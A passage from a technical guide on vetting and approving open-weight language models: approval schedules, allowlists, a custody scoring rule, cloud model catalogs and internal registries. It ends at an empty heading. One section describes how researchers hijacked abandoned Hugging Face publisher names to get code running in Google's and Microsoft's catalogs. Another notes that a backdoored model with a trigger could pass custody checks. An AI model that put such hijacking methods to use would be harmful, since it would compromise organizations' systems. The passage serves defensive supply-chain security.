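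## Deciding which models may be adopted

An inventory covers the models already in use, but the organization also needs a procedure for each new one, starting with a short form and ending with a recorded decision. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research, publishes the guide its staff follow before downloading a language model. The guide covers most of what a reviewer needs to know, but it sets no time limits.

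### From request to decision

LLNL staff first write down the intended use, where the model will run, who will have access, what data they will enter, and which other systems the model will connect to. They then record the exact version, the download source, the license text, the names and formats of the weight files, and any extra settings the loading software needs. These settings often show a reviewer at once whether loading the model will run code. The research group's entry would read `trust_remote_code=True`.

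The group should make two requests for its 8-billion-parameter model, one for experiments and one for the customer service. Both use the same files, but the machines, the data and the people who see the output differ. A single approval would let the customer service go live after a review meant for experiments on a laptop.

LLNL refers doubtful cases to an information system security officer, and tells staff to stop and contact that officer at almost every step. This could create a long queue if there is only one officer. The schedule below, in working days, is suggested for the 40-person group.

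| Step | Who does it | What they decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | An engineer or a script | Whether the form is complete and the model qualifies for automatic approval | Same day |
| Security | Security officer | Which files can run code, and what that code could reach | 3 days |
| License | Whoever handles contracts, with a lawyer for unusual terms | Whether the terms allow this use | 3 days, alongside security |
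| Fitness (production only) | Head of the team that will run the model | Whether it does the job, judging by acceptance test results | 5 days |
| Decision | A named approver | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | 1 day |

An experiment would wait at most five working days for review, and a production service at most ten. If a reviewer misses the deadline, the request should go to the reviewer's manager. Approving late requests automatically would let through the most difficult cases, because they take the longest to review.

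*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar division of roles in a gateway, a server through which staff use outside vendors' models. Platform administrators can make changes for the whole company, while business-unit administrators can act only within their own units, and changes that a business unit requests need approval. In a group of 40, one person may have to do several of these jobs, but the most important separation to keep is that nobody approves their own request.

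Whether a license permits adoption depends on how the model will be used. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that internal use may carry different obligations from building a model into a customer-facing product. Anyone planning to fine-tune a model or pass on the result should confirm that the license permits it. The license label on the hub may not be enough to confirm this. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that 15 prominent verified publishers had labeled with permissive licenses such as MIT or Apache 2.0. Only seven (1.5%) came with both the license text and a copyright notice, and none of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. A missing file leaves the user with less evidence of permission, though it doesn't mean that the publisher would object. LLNL tells staff to store the license and pin the model version.

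Some models are ruled out before any review. Under US Department of Energy guidance, staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) may not use DeepSeek's models on the department's equipment or on any device that can connect to its network, even if they download the weights and run them locally. LLNL also warns that developers may have trained a permitted model on the output of a banned one. A ban on named models would miss this, so staff have to check the training data disclosed in the model card and refer unclear cases to the security officer.

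Data on how long model approvals take are hard to find, but some exist for ordinary software. JFrog (2026), which sells tools for managing software packages, reports a survey of more than 1,500 security and software professionals. Half said that developers typically wait a week or longer for approval of a new open-source package, down from 68% in 2024, and 23% said two weeks or longer. In an older survey by Tidelift, 39% said approval took a week or more. The two surveys had different respondents, so the difference between their results doesn't establish a trend.

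For technical reviews of products and vendors, Georgetown University's *How long can I expect a review to take?* gives a range of a few days to a month or more, which is too wide to plan around. *Processing Times for the NEW Queue*, from the widely used version of Linux called Debian, is more helpful because it plots the median, 90th percentile and 98th percentile waits for package review by month of upload. The research group could publish the same figures for its own requests. A researcher with a difficult case would learn more from the 90th percentile than from an average.

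### Expiry and exceptions

An approval can go out of date even if the files never change. The license may change for later versions, someone may find a flaw in the loading software, or the person responsible for the model may leave. Each of these should prompt a new review, as should a new version or a new use. A fixed expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. For the research group, 90 days for experiments and a year for production would be reasonable starting points. When an approval expires, a model used in an experiment can stop loading, but a production service shouldn't shut down. The service's owner needs a warning a month ahead, and the approver then has to renew the approval or set a date for replacing the model.

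An exception lets someone use a model that breaks a rule. The person who would be accountable for any harm should decide whether to grant it. For an experiment, that could be the head of the research group. For a production service, the head of the organization and the security officer could decide together. The record should state the rule, the reason, any extra safeguard and an end date. For example, the group might allow a pickle checkpoint for 30 days on an isolated machine while an engineer converts it to safetensors.

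Hugging Face's *Network Security* describes an "Always allowed" list, available on the Enterprise Plus plan, that lets an organization make exceptions to its block rules. Each exception needs an end date in the approval record so that people know when to remove it. In JFrog's survey, 38% of respondents named handling exceptions among the security tasks that take up most of their teams' time. If the same exception keeps coming up, the organization probably needs to change the rule.

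### Four kinds of allowlist

In JFrog's survey, 55% of organizations said an automated system maintains their list of approved models, 41% said people maintain it by hand, and 3% said anyone could use any model. The survey doesn't show what checks a model had to pass to get on the list, and JFrog warns that a list is only a list of names if nobody scans its models for malicious files. Which models a list blocks also depends on what its entries refer to.

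| Entries are | What the list admits by mistake | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Anything uploaded from a listed account, including by a thief who has taken it over | Low: a change when the organization adds or drops a publisher |
| Models | Later changes to an approved repository, and a stranger's files if the publisher abandons its name | Moderate: one entry per model |
| Exact versions | Harm that the reviewer missed, and old versions with flaws found since | High: a review and a new entry for every update |
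| File formats | Any model in a permitted format, whoever made it and however it behaves | Low, until a new format or a new flaw appears |

A list of trusted publishers is particularly risky if it replaces other checks. Cloudsmith's *Security policies for HuggingFace models* describes a rule for a package management product that marks models from trusted publishers, such as NVIDIA or Microsoft, as available and skips all later rules. The skipped rules include one that quarantines pickle files and one that quarantines models flagged by the hub's scanners. Cloudsmith calls these checks redundant for "known-good sources", but an attacker with a stolen NVIDIA login could then deliver a malicious pickle that the product would have stopped from an unknown publisher. It would be safer to require a listed publisher and still apply the other rules.

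Red Hat's *Manage and govern model catalog sources in the OpenShift AI dashboard* describes a list that selects by both publisher and model. An administrator chooses a Hugging Face organization, then includes or excludes its models by patterns in their names. A broad pattern saves work but will also admit future models whose names match. Red Hat makes the customer responsible for vetting them.

Approving exact model versions gives the most control. If the research group had approved one of the Mir2k models by name on 25 November, it would have accepted the malicious template that arrived the next day. Approving the exact version would have kept the new template out, but not the trojan already attached to the file. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry service list approved publishers and exact model versions in the same policy. Anyone using both lists should test whether a model must match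 one or both, because the version list would be pointless if matching the publisher were enough. Administrators add new models to the lists by hand.

Rules about file formats are easy to enforce because a script can apply them, but they can block more models than necessary. Cloudsmith's rule catches any repository that contains a risky format, so it would quarantine one with both pickle and safetensors copies of the same weights, even though the Transformers library would load the safetensors copy.

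An organization can use all four lists for different purposes. The research group might apply a format rule to every model, use a publisher list to decide which requests need a closer look, and allow only specific listed versions in production. A list of models by name would then serve only to help researchers find models their colleagues have already tried.

### Raising controls with execution authority

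The more execution authority a model has, the stronger the controls on it should be. Using the same rules for experiments and production would either waste effort on harmless experiments or leave the service exposed. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a way to match the controls to the execution authority. The method covers any outside software component and scores it together with its use, so one model can have several scores.

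Execution authority and three kinds of control each get a score from 0 to 3. The controls are object identity (how firmly the organization knows which files it is admitting), ingress path (how the files get in), and revocation capacity (how quickly and completely the organization can remove them). The table condenses his definitions.

| Score | Execution authority | Object identity | Ingress path | Revocation capacity |
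|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing runs | A moving target, such as a branch | Direct download from the public internet | No record of where it is, and no way to block it |
| 1 | Runs in a test setting without sensitive credentials | A name whose contents can change | Developer's own download, with informal checks | Someone can remove it by hand from known places |
| 2 | Runs on staff machines or in staging, with limited secrets or internal systems | A fixed version or hash | An internal feed, proxy or catalog | The organization can block or replace it centrally |
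| 3 | Can affect production, cloud resources or credentials | A fixed version backed by signatures, provenance or enforced policy | Only a governed route, with scanning, approval and logs | The organization can find every use, block it, rebuild what depended on it and prove it did so |

If A is the authority score and I, G and R are the scores for identity, ingress and revocation, Brandes considers direct admission defensible only when

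min(I, G, R) ≥ A

The lowest of the three control scores has to be at least as high as the authority score. The rule uses the lowest score rather than the average because one control can't make up for another. For example, a fixed version doesn't help an organization remove a malicious model if nobody knows where the model is running.

The scores below apply this to the research group's model. They are judgments, so another reviewer's scores might differ by a point. The group has finished its inventory, so it can remove the model by hand from known places.

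| Use | A | I | G | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on a researcher's laptop, downloaded from `main` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse: every control is too weak, ingress most of all |
| Experiment on an isolated machine, after a colleague's quick check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Admit |
| Production, with the same code as the laptop | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse: every control is too weak |
| Production, with a verified version from an internal registry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Refuse: revocation is too weak |
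| Production, with every copy traceable and removable | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Admit |

For experiments, the easiest fix is to reduce the model's authority. Moving the model to a machine without credentials lowers A from 2 to 1, and having a colleague check the name and files raises G from 0 to 1. If the laptop's cloud keys could change the group's servers, it would score 3 for authority, and the case for moving the model would be even stronger.

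The fourth row shows why a registry isn't enough for production. The group could stop new downloads and replace the model centrally, but it couldn't show that every server and fine-tuned copy had stopped using the old one. To close that gap, it would need complete records and a practiced way of acting on them. Reducing the model's authority is harder here because Brandes's definition of level 3 includes influence over "model-serving behavior". Read literally, that keeps a customer-facing model at 3 even after the group converts the weights and removes the remote code. When an organization can't close a gap itself, he suggests using an intermediary, such as a cloud provider's model catalog, or keeping the model out of production. In his example, a model that needs remote code in production scores 3 for authority and 1 for everything else, and he predicts that organizations under heavy outside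 scrutiny will use an intermediary.

This is one independent researcher's proposal, and nobody has shown that organizations following it have fewer incidents. Brandes published a plan for testing whether organizations behave as he predicts, but he had coded no cases when he registered it. He also acknowledges that independent scorers are needed to show that people apply the method consistently. Some of the definitions overlap. For identity, a model loaded from `main` fits both level 0 (a branch) and level 1 (a repository whose contents can change). The rule also assumes, for convenience and without measurements to support it, that a score of 2 for identity protects as well as a 2 for revocation. The proposal is most useful as a prompt to ask which control is weakest.

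The rule does not consider how a model behaves, so it can admit one with a backdoor in its weights. Suppose the publisher has signed the files, the group has fixed the version and scanned it, every download goes through the internal registry, and the group can remove every copy within an hour. All three controls score 3, so the rule admits the model to production, where it misbehaves whenever a customer types the trigger. A model that gives dangerous advice without a backdoor would also pass.

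Brandes deliberately excludes model behavior, licensing, privacy and export control from his rule. He treats them as separate checks, arguing that if the rule covered every reason for refusing a model, no evidence could count against it. That is a fair choice for a theory, but an organization would be mistaken to use the score as its whole approval process. A model must also pass license and fitness reviews, however high its custody score. The controls are still useful against a harmful model, because good revocation limits how long it stays in use after someone notices the problem.

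### When approval is too slow

Researchers can load most public models with one line of code, so a week's wait for permission tempts them not to ask. JFrog suggests that shorter waits for software packages give developers less reason to bypass the approval process, though its survey didn't measure how many did. There is some evidence that people also bypass refusals, since developers in posts collected by Siddiq and colleagues edited model files to get past restrictions on remote code.

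However, JFrog also argues that a minimum wait of several days can protect against hijacked packages, because it gives other people time to notice an attack. The same reasoning applies to a model version released yesterday, but not to one that has been public and unchanged for six months. The group could therefore hold new versions for a week, except for those that fix a security flaw, without delaying requests for older ones.

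The usual answer to the objection is a faster route for low-risk requests, such as automatic approval by file format. A script could approve an experiment immediately if all the weights are in safetensors, the repository has no Python files, the configuration points to no other repository and the loading library already supports the architecture. The script should record the exact version it approved. LLNL rates safetensors as low risk only when the user doesn't turn on settings that load additional code or templates. It also wants staff to use tools to check the extra content in GGUF files. Automatic approval shouldn't extend to production, because nobody can tell from the format who made the model or how it behaves.

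The group's own model would fail this check on both its pickle checkpoint and its modeling file. It could still qualify for a second fast route, which covers experiments on isolated machines. LLNL advises running the model software in a container or sandbox that can reach only the data and networks it needs, with outbound internet access blocked. Someone therefore has to download the files beforehand and copy them in. The group also has to set up and maintain the machine, and researchers lose some convenience. Experiments that need live web access or confidential data wouldn't qualify.

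The main danger of both routes is that a successful experiment becomes a service without another review. The 90-day expiry and tying each approval to one use both help, but the production servers also have to block anything that isn't on the production list.

The group can test its rules before enforcing them. It can count how many of the 36 models in its inventory would have qualified for automatic approval, how many would have needed an isolated machine and how many would have needed a full review. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes running new controls in "shadow mode" first, in which the system applies a rule without blocking anything. If most of the 36 would have needed a full review, the automatic check is probably too narrow, and the group can widen it before researchers start looking for ways around it.

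## Relying on a cloud provider's model catalog

An organization can shorten its review by using models a cloud provider has already looked at. A model catalog is a provider's list of models that customers can start running in a few steps, usually on the provider's machines. Google's is Model Garden, Microsoft's is the Foundry catalog, Amazon's is Bedrock, and Red Hat's is part of OpenShift AI, a product for running models.

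The customer may leave it to the provider to choose candidate models, check their files, store the weights, patch the software that runs them and decide when to withdraw them. The customer may also hand over its users' prompts. With Foundry's pay-per-use models, for example, Microsoft hosts the model and processes the prompts and replies. The controls available to the customer depend on the provider, and often on the individual model.

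### What each provider does with Hugging Face models

All three catalogs below offer models from Hugging Face. The entries come mainly from documents that Google Cloud, Microsoft and Red Hat publish for customers. Microsoft's column describes managed compute, a service still in public preview.

| | Google Model Garden | Microsoft Foundry | Red Hat OpenShift AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | Google blocks models that Hugging Face's scanners rate unsafe | Microsoft accepts only safetensors weights, and repairs or excludes models that need outside code | Red Hat does not validate the models |
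| License | Customer reads it on the model card | Microsoft reviews it against its distribution policy | Customer checks it |
| Behavior | Google tests that the model can be deployed | Microsoft tests speed and whether the interface works | Customer tests it |
| Source of weights | Hugging Face, by name, when Unit 42 tested it | Microsoft's storage, after one copy from Hugging Face | Hugging Face, so the servers need outside network access |
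| Patching | Google patches the containers it supplies | Microsoft patches running deployments automatically | Not stated in the catalog guide |
| Withdrawal | Google removes models flagged as malware | Microsoft sets retirement dates | Administrator can switch a source off |
| Disclaimer | No guarantee against vulnerabilities or malicious code | No service-level agreement; not recommended for production | No guarantee of security |

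Google's malware check is Hugging Face's scan, so it misses the same malware. Google repeats the check daily. It warns customers about models that the scanners flag as suspicious or that may run remote code, but still lets them deploy these models. The research group's model would probably carry that warning if it were in Model Garden, because its repository includes a pickle file and custom code.

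Microsoft screens more strictly, and would have to convert or exclude the group's model. Because conversion changes the hashes, the group would need to ask what Microsoft had changed. Microsoft also validates the weights against the model card. This could catch a faulty upload, but it is a weak test of a dishonest publisher because the publisher wrote the card. Microsoft's published steps don't include checks for backdoors or harmful answers, and managed compute has no built-in content filter during the preview. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports, secondhand, that Microsoft also scans its most prominent models for backdoors and tampering. Even if that is correct, less prominent models don't get those scans.

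Hugging Face (2026) describes the same collection slightly differently. It says remote code is allowed if it has been "rigorously reviewed", and it calls the models production-ready, although Microsoft advises against using them in production during the preview. Both companies say the collection contains only safetensors files, yet both also list software for running GGUF files. A customer should resolve these differences with Microsoft in writing before relying on either description.

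A catalog saves the most work on patching. When researchers found flaws in TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, customers using Google's ready-made containers on its managed platform didn't need to do anything, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. Customers who ran the same containers elsewhere, or had built their own, had to make sure the program's management interface wasn't open to the internet. An organization that customizes a provider's container may therefore become responsible for its patching without realizing it.

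Catalogs also cost money and limit choice. Microsoft bills managed compute by the hour for each accelerator, the specialized chip that runs the model:

cost = accelerators per instance × instances × hours × hourly rate

The group's 16 gigabytes of weights would fit on one 80-gigabyte accelerator, so one instance running all month would cost about 730 times the hourly rate, even if few customers used it. The model also has to be in the catalog. Google gives priority to widely used models, so a specialist model with few users may never be added.

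### Curated models and the models listed beside them

Microsoft divides its catalog of more than 1,900 models into two groups. It evaluates, hosts and supports the models it sells directly, and offers a service-level agreement for them, a contractual promise about matters such as uptime. The rest, which make up most of the catalog, come from partners and the community, and Microsoft says their providers typically validate them. It directs customers who need help with the Hugging Face collection to Hugging Face's forum. Microsoft's terms classify models from other companies as "Non-Microsoft Products", and the customer remains responsible for choosing a suitable model and using it lawfully. A small company could reasonably but wrongly assume that Microsoft evaluates and supports every model in the catalog.

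Google scans the weights of models from featured partners to confirm that they are authentic. It also adds popular Hugging Face models automatically. Google has verified the deployment settings for some of these, while software generates the settings for others. Google Cloud's *Use models in Model Garden* explains that customers can filter the list to show only models with verified settings. Those models should run, but verification doesn't mean that anyone has read their code. Google Cloud recommends that customers do their own security checks before using a model in production.

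The default sources in Red Hat's model catalog include one named "Red Hat AI validated". An administrator can also add Hugging Face organizations, whose models then appear in the same catalog even though Red Hat has not validated them. A researcher who finds one of these models may assume that Red Hat checked it. The administrator could prevent this by giving each added source a name that shows its status, such as "Hugging Face, not reviewed".

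Google and Microsoft both use popularity to choose community models for their catalogs, but popularity is no better evidence of safety there than it is on the hub.

### Reused publisher names

An attacker who registers an abandoned publisher name on Hugging Face can also reach people who use a cloud provider's catalog. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how Unit 42 tested this on Google's and Microsoft's catalogs.

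An attacker can take over a model's old address in two ways. In the simpler case, a publisher deletes its account and its models disappear. Anyone who requests one gets an error until an attacker registers the account name and uploads a model at the old address. In the other case, a publisher transfers its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so users' code keeps working. If the publisher then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and requests go to the attacker's model. Users see no interruption, so they have no reason to investigate.

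The researchers checked whether the publishers of models in Model Garden, the catalog of Google's Vertex AI platform, still existed on Hugging Face. Several models that Google marked as verified no longer had a publisher. The researchers registered one of the missing names and uploaded a model containing a program that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited access within Google's cloud.

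Unit 42 repeated the test on Microsoft's catalog, then called Azure AI Foundry, and gained the permissions of the endpoint, the service through which applications reach the model. This gave it initial access to the customer's Azure environment. It later removed the malicious code from both models. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several models with abandoned names, and thousands of open-source projects requested such models. Unit 42 didn't report any real attack of this kind, and "several" models is too vague to show how exposed a typical customer was. The tests do show that a model's listing in either catalog didn't prove who had published its files.

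Google responded by scanning daily for models whose publisher accounts no longer exist and blocking their deployment. This should remove most abandoned models. But if an account is deleted and someone else registers its name before the next scan, a scan that looks only for missing accounts would not catch the change. Unit 42 does not say whether Google also checks for a change of owner.

The original report describes no specific fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face. Microsoft's newer service copies the weights once and serves them from its own storage, so someone who registers the name later can't replace that copy. This design may not have been a response to the finding, because Microsoft (2025) had announced plans to host some Hugging Face weights on Azure months before Unit 42 published. It protects only deployments on the new service, and only if Microsoft copied the right publisher's files.

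A hub could prevent much of this by not reissuing names. When the owner of a popular public code repository renames their account, GitHub permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name, according to its *Username reference*. A project qualifies if, for example, it was copied more than 100 times in the week before the change. Less popular projects don't get this protection, so a similar rule for models would still leave specialist models exposed.

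Customers can protect themselves by requesting an exact commit and by checking the model names in their inventory. If a name returns a "not found" error or redirects from an account that no longer exists, an attacker may be able to claim it. Customers have to check before anyone takes the name, because an attacker's model would load without an error.

Providers' own software can also have flaws. The Hacker News (2026) describes one in Google's development kit for Vertex AI that let an attacker replace a customer's uploaded model before the service loaded it. In Unit 42's test, the attacker could then reach other models in the same Google-managed project. The flaw affected models that customers uploaded, so a well-curated catalog would not have prevented it.

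### When a model leaves the catalog

Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch, though some publishers set a shorter period. New customers cannot get access after 12 months. Microsoft notifies customers with active deployments at least 60 days before retirement and grants no extensions. It can act faster if it finds a security problem, which helps when a model turns out to be malicious.

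Microsoft automatically replaces retiring models on some types of deployment. In one example it gives, it moved customers from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. A service that passed an acceptance test on the old model would then run on a model the customer might never have tested. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the service then stops working on the retirement date.

Cloud providers retire open models too. Microsoft set 13 June 2026 as the retirement date for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is the same size as the research group's model, and named no replacement. An organization with its own copy of the weights could move the model to other machines if the license allowed it, but one that had only called the model through Microsoft would first have to find the same version elsewhere.

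The Dell Enterprise Hub, which offers models packaged for Dell's hardware, removed ten entries on 5 October 2025, including a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Three of the ten were for training only. The hub removes deprecated models after several months without use, so models with few users are most at risk. From February 2026, the hub's containers no longer include model weights and instead download them from Hugging Face at startup. A team using the new containers therefore depends on Hugging Face as well as Dell. Microsoft, by contrast, keeps its own copies of the weights.

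A provider can also close the whole catalog. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 July that it would shut down GitHub Models on 30 July, including for existing customers. It scheduled two short interruptions beforehand so that customers would notice which of their systems still depended on the catalog.

### When a catalog is enough

A catalog can do the job without further controls when all of these are true:

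- The provider evaluates and supports the particular model, rather than only listing it.
- The provider serves a fixed copy from its own storage, and the customer has chosen the version.
- No code from the publisher runs, or the provider has reviewed it and accepts responsibility for it.
- The customer could switch to another model within the notice period.
- A wrong or harmful answer would do little damage.

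An experiment with public data could meet all five. The research group's customer service wouldn't meet the last, because none of these providers tests a model on the group's own task, and bad answers go straight to customers. Under Brandes's rule, a curated catalog scores only 2 out of 3 for how files get in, which is too low for a production model with an authority score of 3. Google, like Microsoft, lets administrators restrict staff to chosen models, which would help raise the score, but someone at the organization still has to choose the models.

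Before signing a contract, the organization can put these questions to any provider, including Amazon:

1. Who selected this model, and who will help if it fails?
2. Which checks did you run on this exact version, and can customers still deploy a model that you rate suspicious?
3. Do you keep your own copy of the weights? If you fetch them from a hub, do you request an exact commit, and would you notice a new owner behind the same name?
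4. Have you converted, compressed or edited the publisher's files, and can you give us the hashes before and after?
5. What can change in a running deployment without our approval? Hugging Face's sample code for Foundry requests version 1 of a model but the latest version of its deployment template, which sets the serving software, the context length and any compression.
6. How much notice do you give before retiring a model, who receives it, and can we take our fine-tuned weights with us?
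7. If you discover that a model is malicious, will you tell customers who have already deployed it? Removing it from the catalog page may not stop the copies that are running.

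## Routing downloads through an internal registry

An organization can have everyone load models from its internal registry instead of the public hub if it needs a model no cloud catalog offers or wants to control which version runs. Most examples below use Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software, because JFrog documents its use with Hugging Face models in detail and attackers broke into Artifactory servers in 2026.

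### From the hub to production

The route begins with a caching proxy, a server that fetches files from a public hub on users' behalf and keeps copies. The research group's 8-billion-parameter model would travel like this:

1. The group sets `HF_ENDPOINT` on every machine to the registry's internal address. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* gives the default as `huggingface.co`. The researcher's code doesn't change. According to JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*, users also replace their Hugging Face token with one from the registry and raise the time limits on requests to a full day, since large models can be slow to arrive.

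2. The researcher runs `from_pretrained`. If the registry holds the model, it loads as before. If not, the load fails and the researcher fills in the request form.

3. Once the request passes triage, a script tells the proxy to fetch one exact commit from the hub.

4. The files wait in quarantine, a holding area that researchers and production servers can't read.

5. Checks run on the quarantined files, in this case mainly on the pickle checkpoint and the modeling file.

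6. If the files pass, a script promotes them, which means copying them from quarantine into the registry. It also records their hashes. Promotion has to copy the files that passed, because downloading them again could bring in different ones, as in the Diffusers flaws described earlier.

7. Production servers load the model from the registry. A new server gets the same files as the old ones, even if the publisher has since changed `main` or deleted the model.

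Routing downloads through the registry also covers models that point to code in a second repository. The library requests that code from the registry too, so the model won't load unless somebody has approved the second repository.

In Artifactory, a proxy to an outside source is a "remote" repository and the organization's own store is a "local" one. A "virtual" repository combines several repositories under one address. If it includes the remote one, a request for an unapproved model goes through to the hub. Virtual repositories also support only `snapshot_download`, which downloads a whole repository at once. Researchers should therefore use the address of a local repository.

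The group needs three stores, each with its own permissions:

| Store | Who can add files | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | The caching proxy | The checking process and the promotion scripts |
| Registry for experiments | The promotion script for experiments | Researchers |
| Registry for production | The promotion script for production, after the named approver agrees | Production servers |

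### Blocking the direct route

`HF_ENDPOINT` is a setting that a researcher can delete and a new laptop may lack. Web browsers ignore it, and Ollama fetches models from its own site. The registry is compulsory only when the network blocks all connections to the hubs except those from the proxy.

Requiring downloads to go through the registry is easiest to enforce on servers, because a production server rarely needs the open internet. The organization can block all outbound connections except to a short list of addresses. This also makes it harder for malicious code already on the server to send out stolen credentials.

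Laptops are harder to restrict because researchers need the web and will want to read model cards. Blocking only the servers that deliver large files, and leaving the hub's website open, would stop most weights but let through small files, including Python code. The credential-stealing repository described earlier had no weights, so it would still get in. The servers to block would include Cloudfront, a delivery network that many other websites also use, because Hugging Face's source code shows that files of more than a few megabytes can come from it. A set of personal notes, wener.me's *Hugging Face*, lists further addresses for the hub's newer transfer system.

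A proxy that decrypts traffic can block downloads from the hub while allowing the pages people read, because download addresses contain the segment `/resolve/`. It needs further rules for Git, and people can still copy code from a page by hand. A group that doesn't want to decrypt traffic could block the hub completely on machines that run models and let people read model cards on other devices.

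A block on the office network doesn't cover home connections, phones, USB drives or cloud accounts that researchers opened themselves, so the inventory searches remain necessary. Turning on the block while the registry is empty would stop people's work. The group could first spend a few weeks only logging the downloads it would stop, then approve the most requested models before enforcing the block.

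### A cache, a mirror or an offline copy

A caching proxy without quarantine does not vet the models it downloads. If a researcher requests a malicious model, the proxy fetches and caches it, then serves the same files faster to everyone who requests it later. People may also trust the model more because it comes from an internal address.

A cache can prolong an attack. JFrog advertises that a customer's cached copy of a model keeps working after the publisher deletes the original. This helps when a company withdraws a model that a service depends on. But malware also stays in the cache after Hugging Face removes it, so somebody has to notice the removal and delete the cached copy. Vendors sell scanning alongside caching, and JFrog says its product can block threats as they arrive. A buyer needs to check that scanning is on and find out what happens to a model while the scan runs.

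Storing a file in a registry does not make it safe to open. JFrog's *Machine Learning Repositories* lists `.pkl`, `.pth` and `.joblib` among the accepted file types, and all three can contain pickles.

The internal registry described above is a curated mirror, a store to which staff add models they have chosen. An offline copy is for machines with no connection to the hub, so someone has to carry the files to them.

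| | Caching proxy alone | Curated mirror | Offline copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow for the first user, fast for everyone after | Fast once approved; new models wait for review | Fast once there; new models wait for review and transfer |
| Staleness | Low: new versions arrive on request | As old as the last promotion | Highest, and security fixes arrive late too |
| Labor | Setup and patching | A review for every version | A review and a manual transfer for every version |
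| Vetting | None unless added | Whatever the checks cover | Whatever the checks cover |

The research group could use all three, with the proxy sending downloads to quarantine, the mirror serving most people, and offline copies going to the isolated machines for risky experiments. On those machines, setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` makes Hugging Face's library use only files already on disk, so loading doesn't hang while the library tries to reach the hub.

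### Gated models and shared tokens

Some publishers gate their models, requiring users to accept terms before downloading. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models are commonly gated. JFrog recommends that an administrator enter one set of credentials on the proxy, giving every authorized user access "with no individual license acceptance".

JFrog presents this as a benefit, but it may not be what the publisher intended. The person who handles licenses should check whether one employee can accept the terms for the whole organization, or whether each user must. The registry should restrict each gated model to the people its terms cover. Otherwise a contractor or a student on placement could use a model without having seen those terms.

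JFrog gives conflicting advice on which Hugging Face token to use. Its setup guide tells administrators to create a read token from their own profile. Its article on model management warns against personal tokens because they stop working when the employee leaves, are subject to that person's request limit and leave no organization-level record. The article's advice is better. Hugging Face introduced service accounts for Enterprise organizations in June 2026, and these may suit a proxy because no employee owns them. Either kind of token should be read-only.

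Anyone who can use the proxy also gets the access its token grants. One of the Artifactory flaws that JFrog published in August 2026 let people without an account reach restricted content through a proxy that held credentials, if an administrator had configured it in a particular way. The token should give access only to the private and gated models that the group needs.

### Request limits on the hub

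Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* lists how many requests users could make in any five minutes as of September 2025. Users without a token could make 3,000 file requests per IP address, free accounts 5,000, and each member of an Enterprise organization 50,000. Requests for information about models had lower limits, starting at 500 for users without a token. Anyone who exceeds a limit gets an error.

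An office often has a single internet address, so the group's 40 researchers would share the limit of 3,000 requests every five minutes. If each load made 20 requests, they could start 150 loads in that time, which is more than 40 people are likely to start by hand. Automated tests and large clusters can easily exceed the limit. In the forum post *Too Many Requests Error When Accessing Hugging Face API Without Authentication*, Mikhail describes tests that failed this way because his team, for security reasons, didn't want to put a token on the test machines.

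A caching proxy solves that team's problem. Only the proxy holds a Hugging Face token, and it fetches each file once, no matter how many machines load it. The proxy can still hit its own account's limit when the cache is new and everyone needs different files. According to JFrog, customers who still hit limits have nearly always put a personal token on the proxy.

### Storage and transfer

At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and keeping three versions takes 420. To find the transfer time, convert to bits and divide by the network speed:

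140 GB × 8 = 1,120 gigabits

1,120 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 16 GB | 140 GB |
| Three versions | 48 GB | 420 GB |
| One server loading at 1 Gbit/s | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Ten servers sharing 1 Gbit/s | 21 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

These times are best cases, because other traffic will slow the transfers. Storing the models is easy. If all 36 models in the group's inventory were as big as its 8-billion-parameter model, one copy of each would take 576 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. The delay in the last row of the table is a bigger problem than disk space, since a production service that restarts on ten servers could be down for hours. A network running at 10 gigabits per second would cut the three hours to 19 minutes, and keeping a copy on each server's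 own disk also helps.

Artifactory stores identical files once and links to them, so promoting a model from quarantine to production on the same server uses no extra space. If quarantine and production run on separate servers, an attacker who breaks into the one connected to the hub doesn't automatically control the one that supplies production. This doubles the storage, but the added cost is small for a 140-gigabyte model.

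Hugging Face's transfer system, Xet, reduces some of these costs. It cuts files into small chunks and stores each distinct chunk once, so a computer that already has one version of a model downloads only the chunks that changed. In JFrog's example, changing 2% of a 50-gigabyte model means moving the changed chunks instead of another 50 gigabytes. That example favors Xet, because ordinary fine-tuning changes most of a model's numbers slightly and leaves few identical chunks. The savings will be larger when the developer kept some layers fixed. JFrog also claims that repeat downloads are up to 3.7 times faster, but gives no typical figure.

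Downloading through Xet requires Artifactory 7.139.1 or later and version 0.30 or later of Hugging Face's library. Artifactory supports Xet only in remote repositories, and JFrog warns that it can cause failures in virtual ones. JFrog also mentions a rare fault in which a fast download finishes but the file is assembled incorrectly. A hash check would catch this. *Model Download Hangs*, a support page from Neutree, whose software runs models, describes downloads that stall without an error on unreliable networks. Setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_XET` to 1 turns Xet off and restores ordinary downloads.

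### The 2026 change of layout

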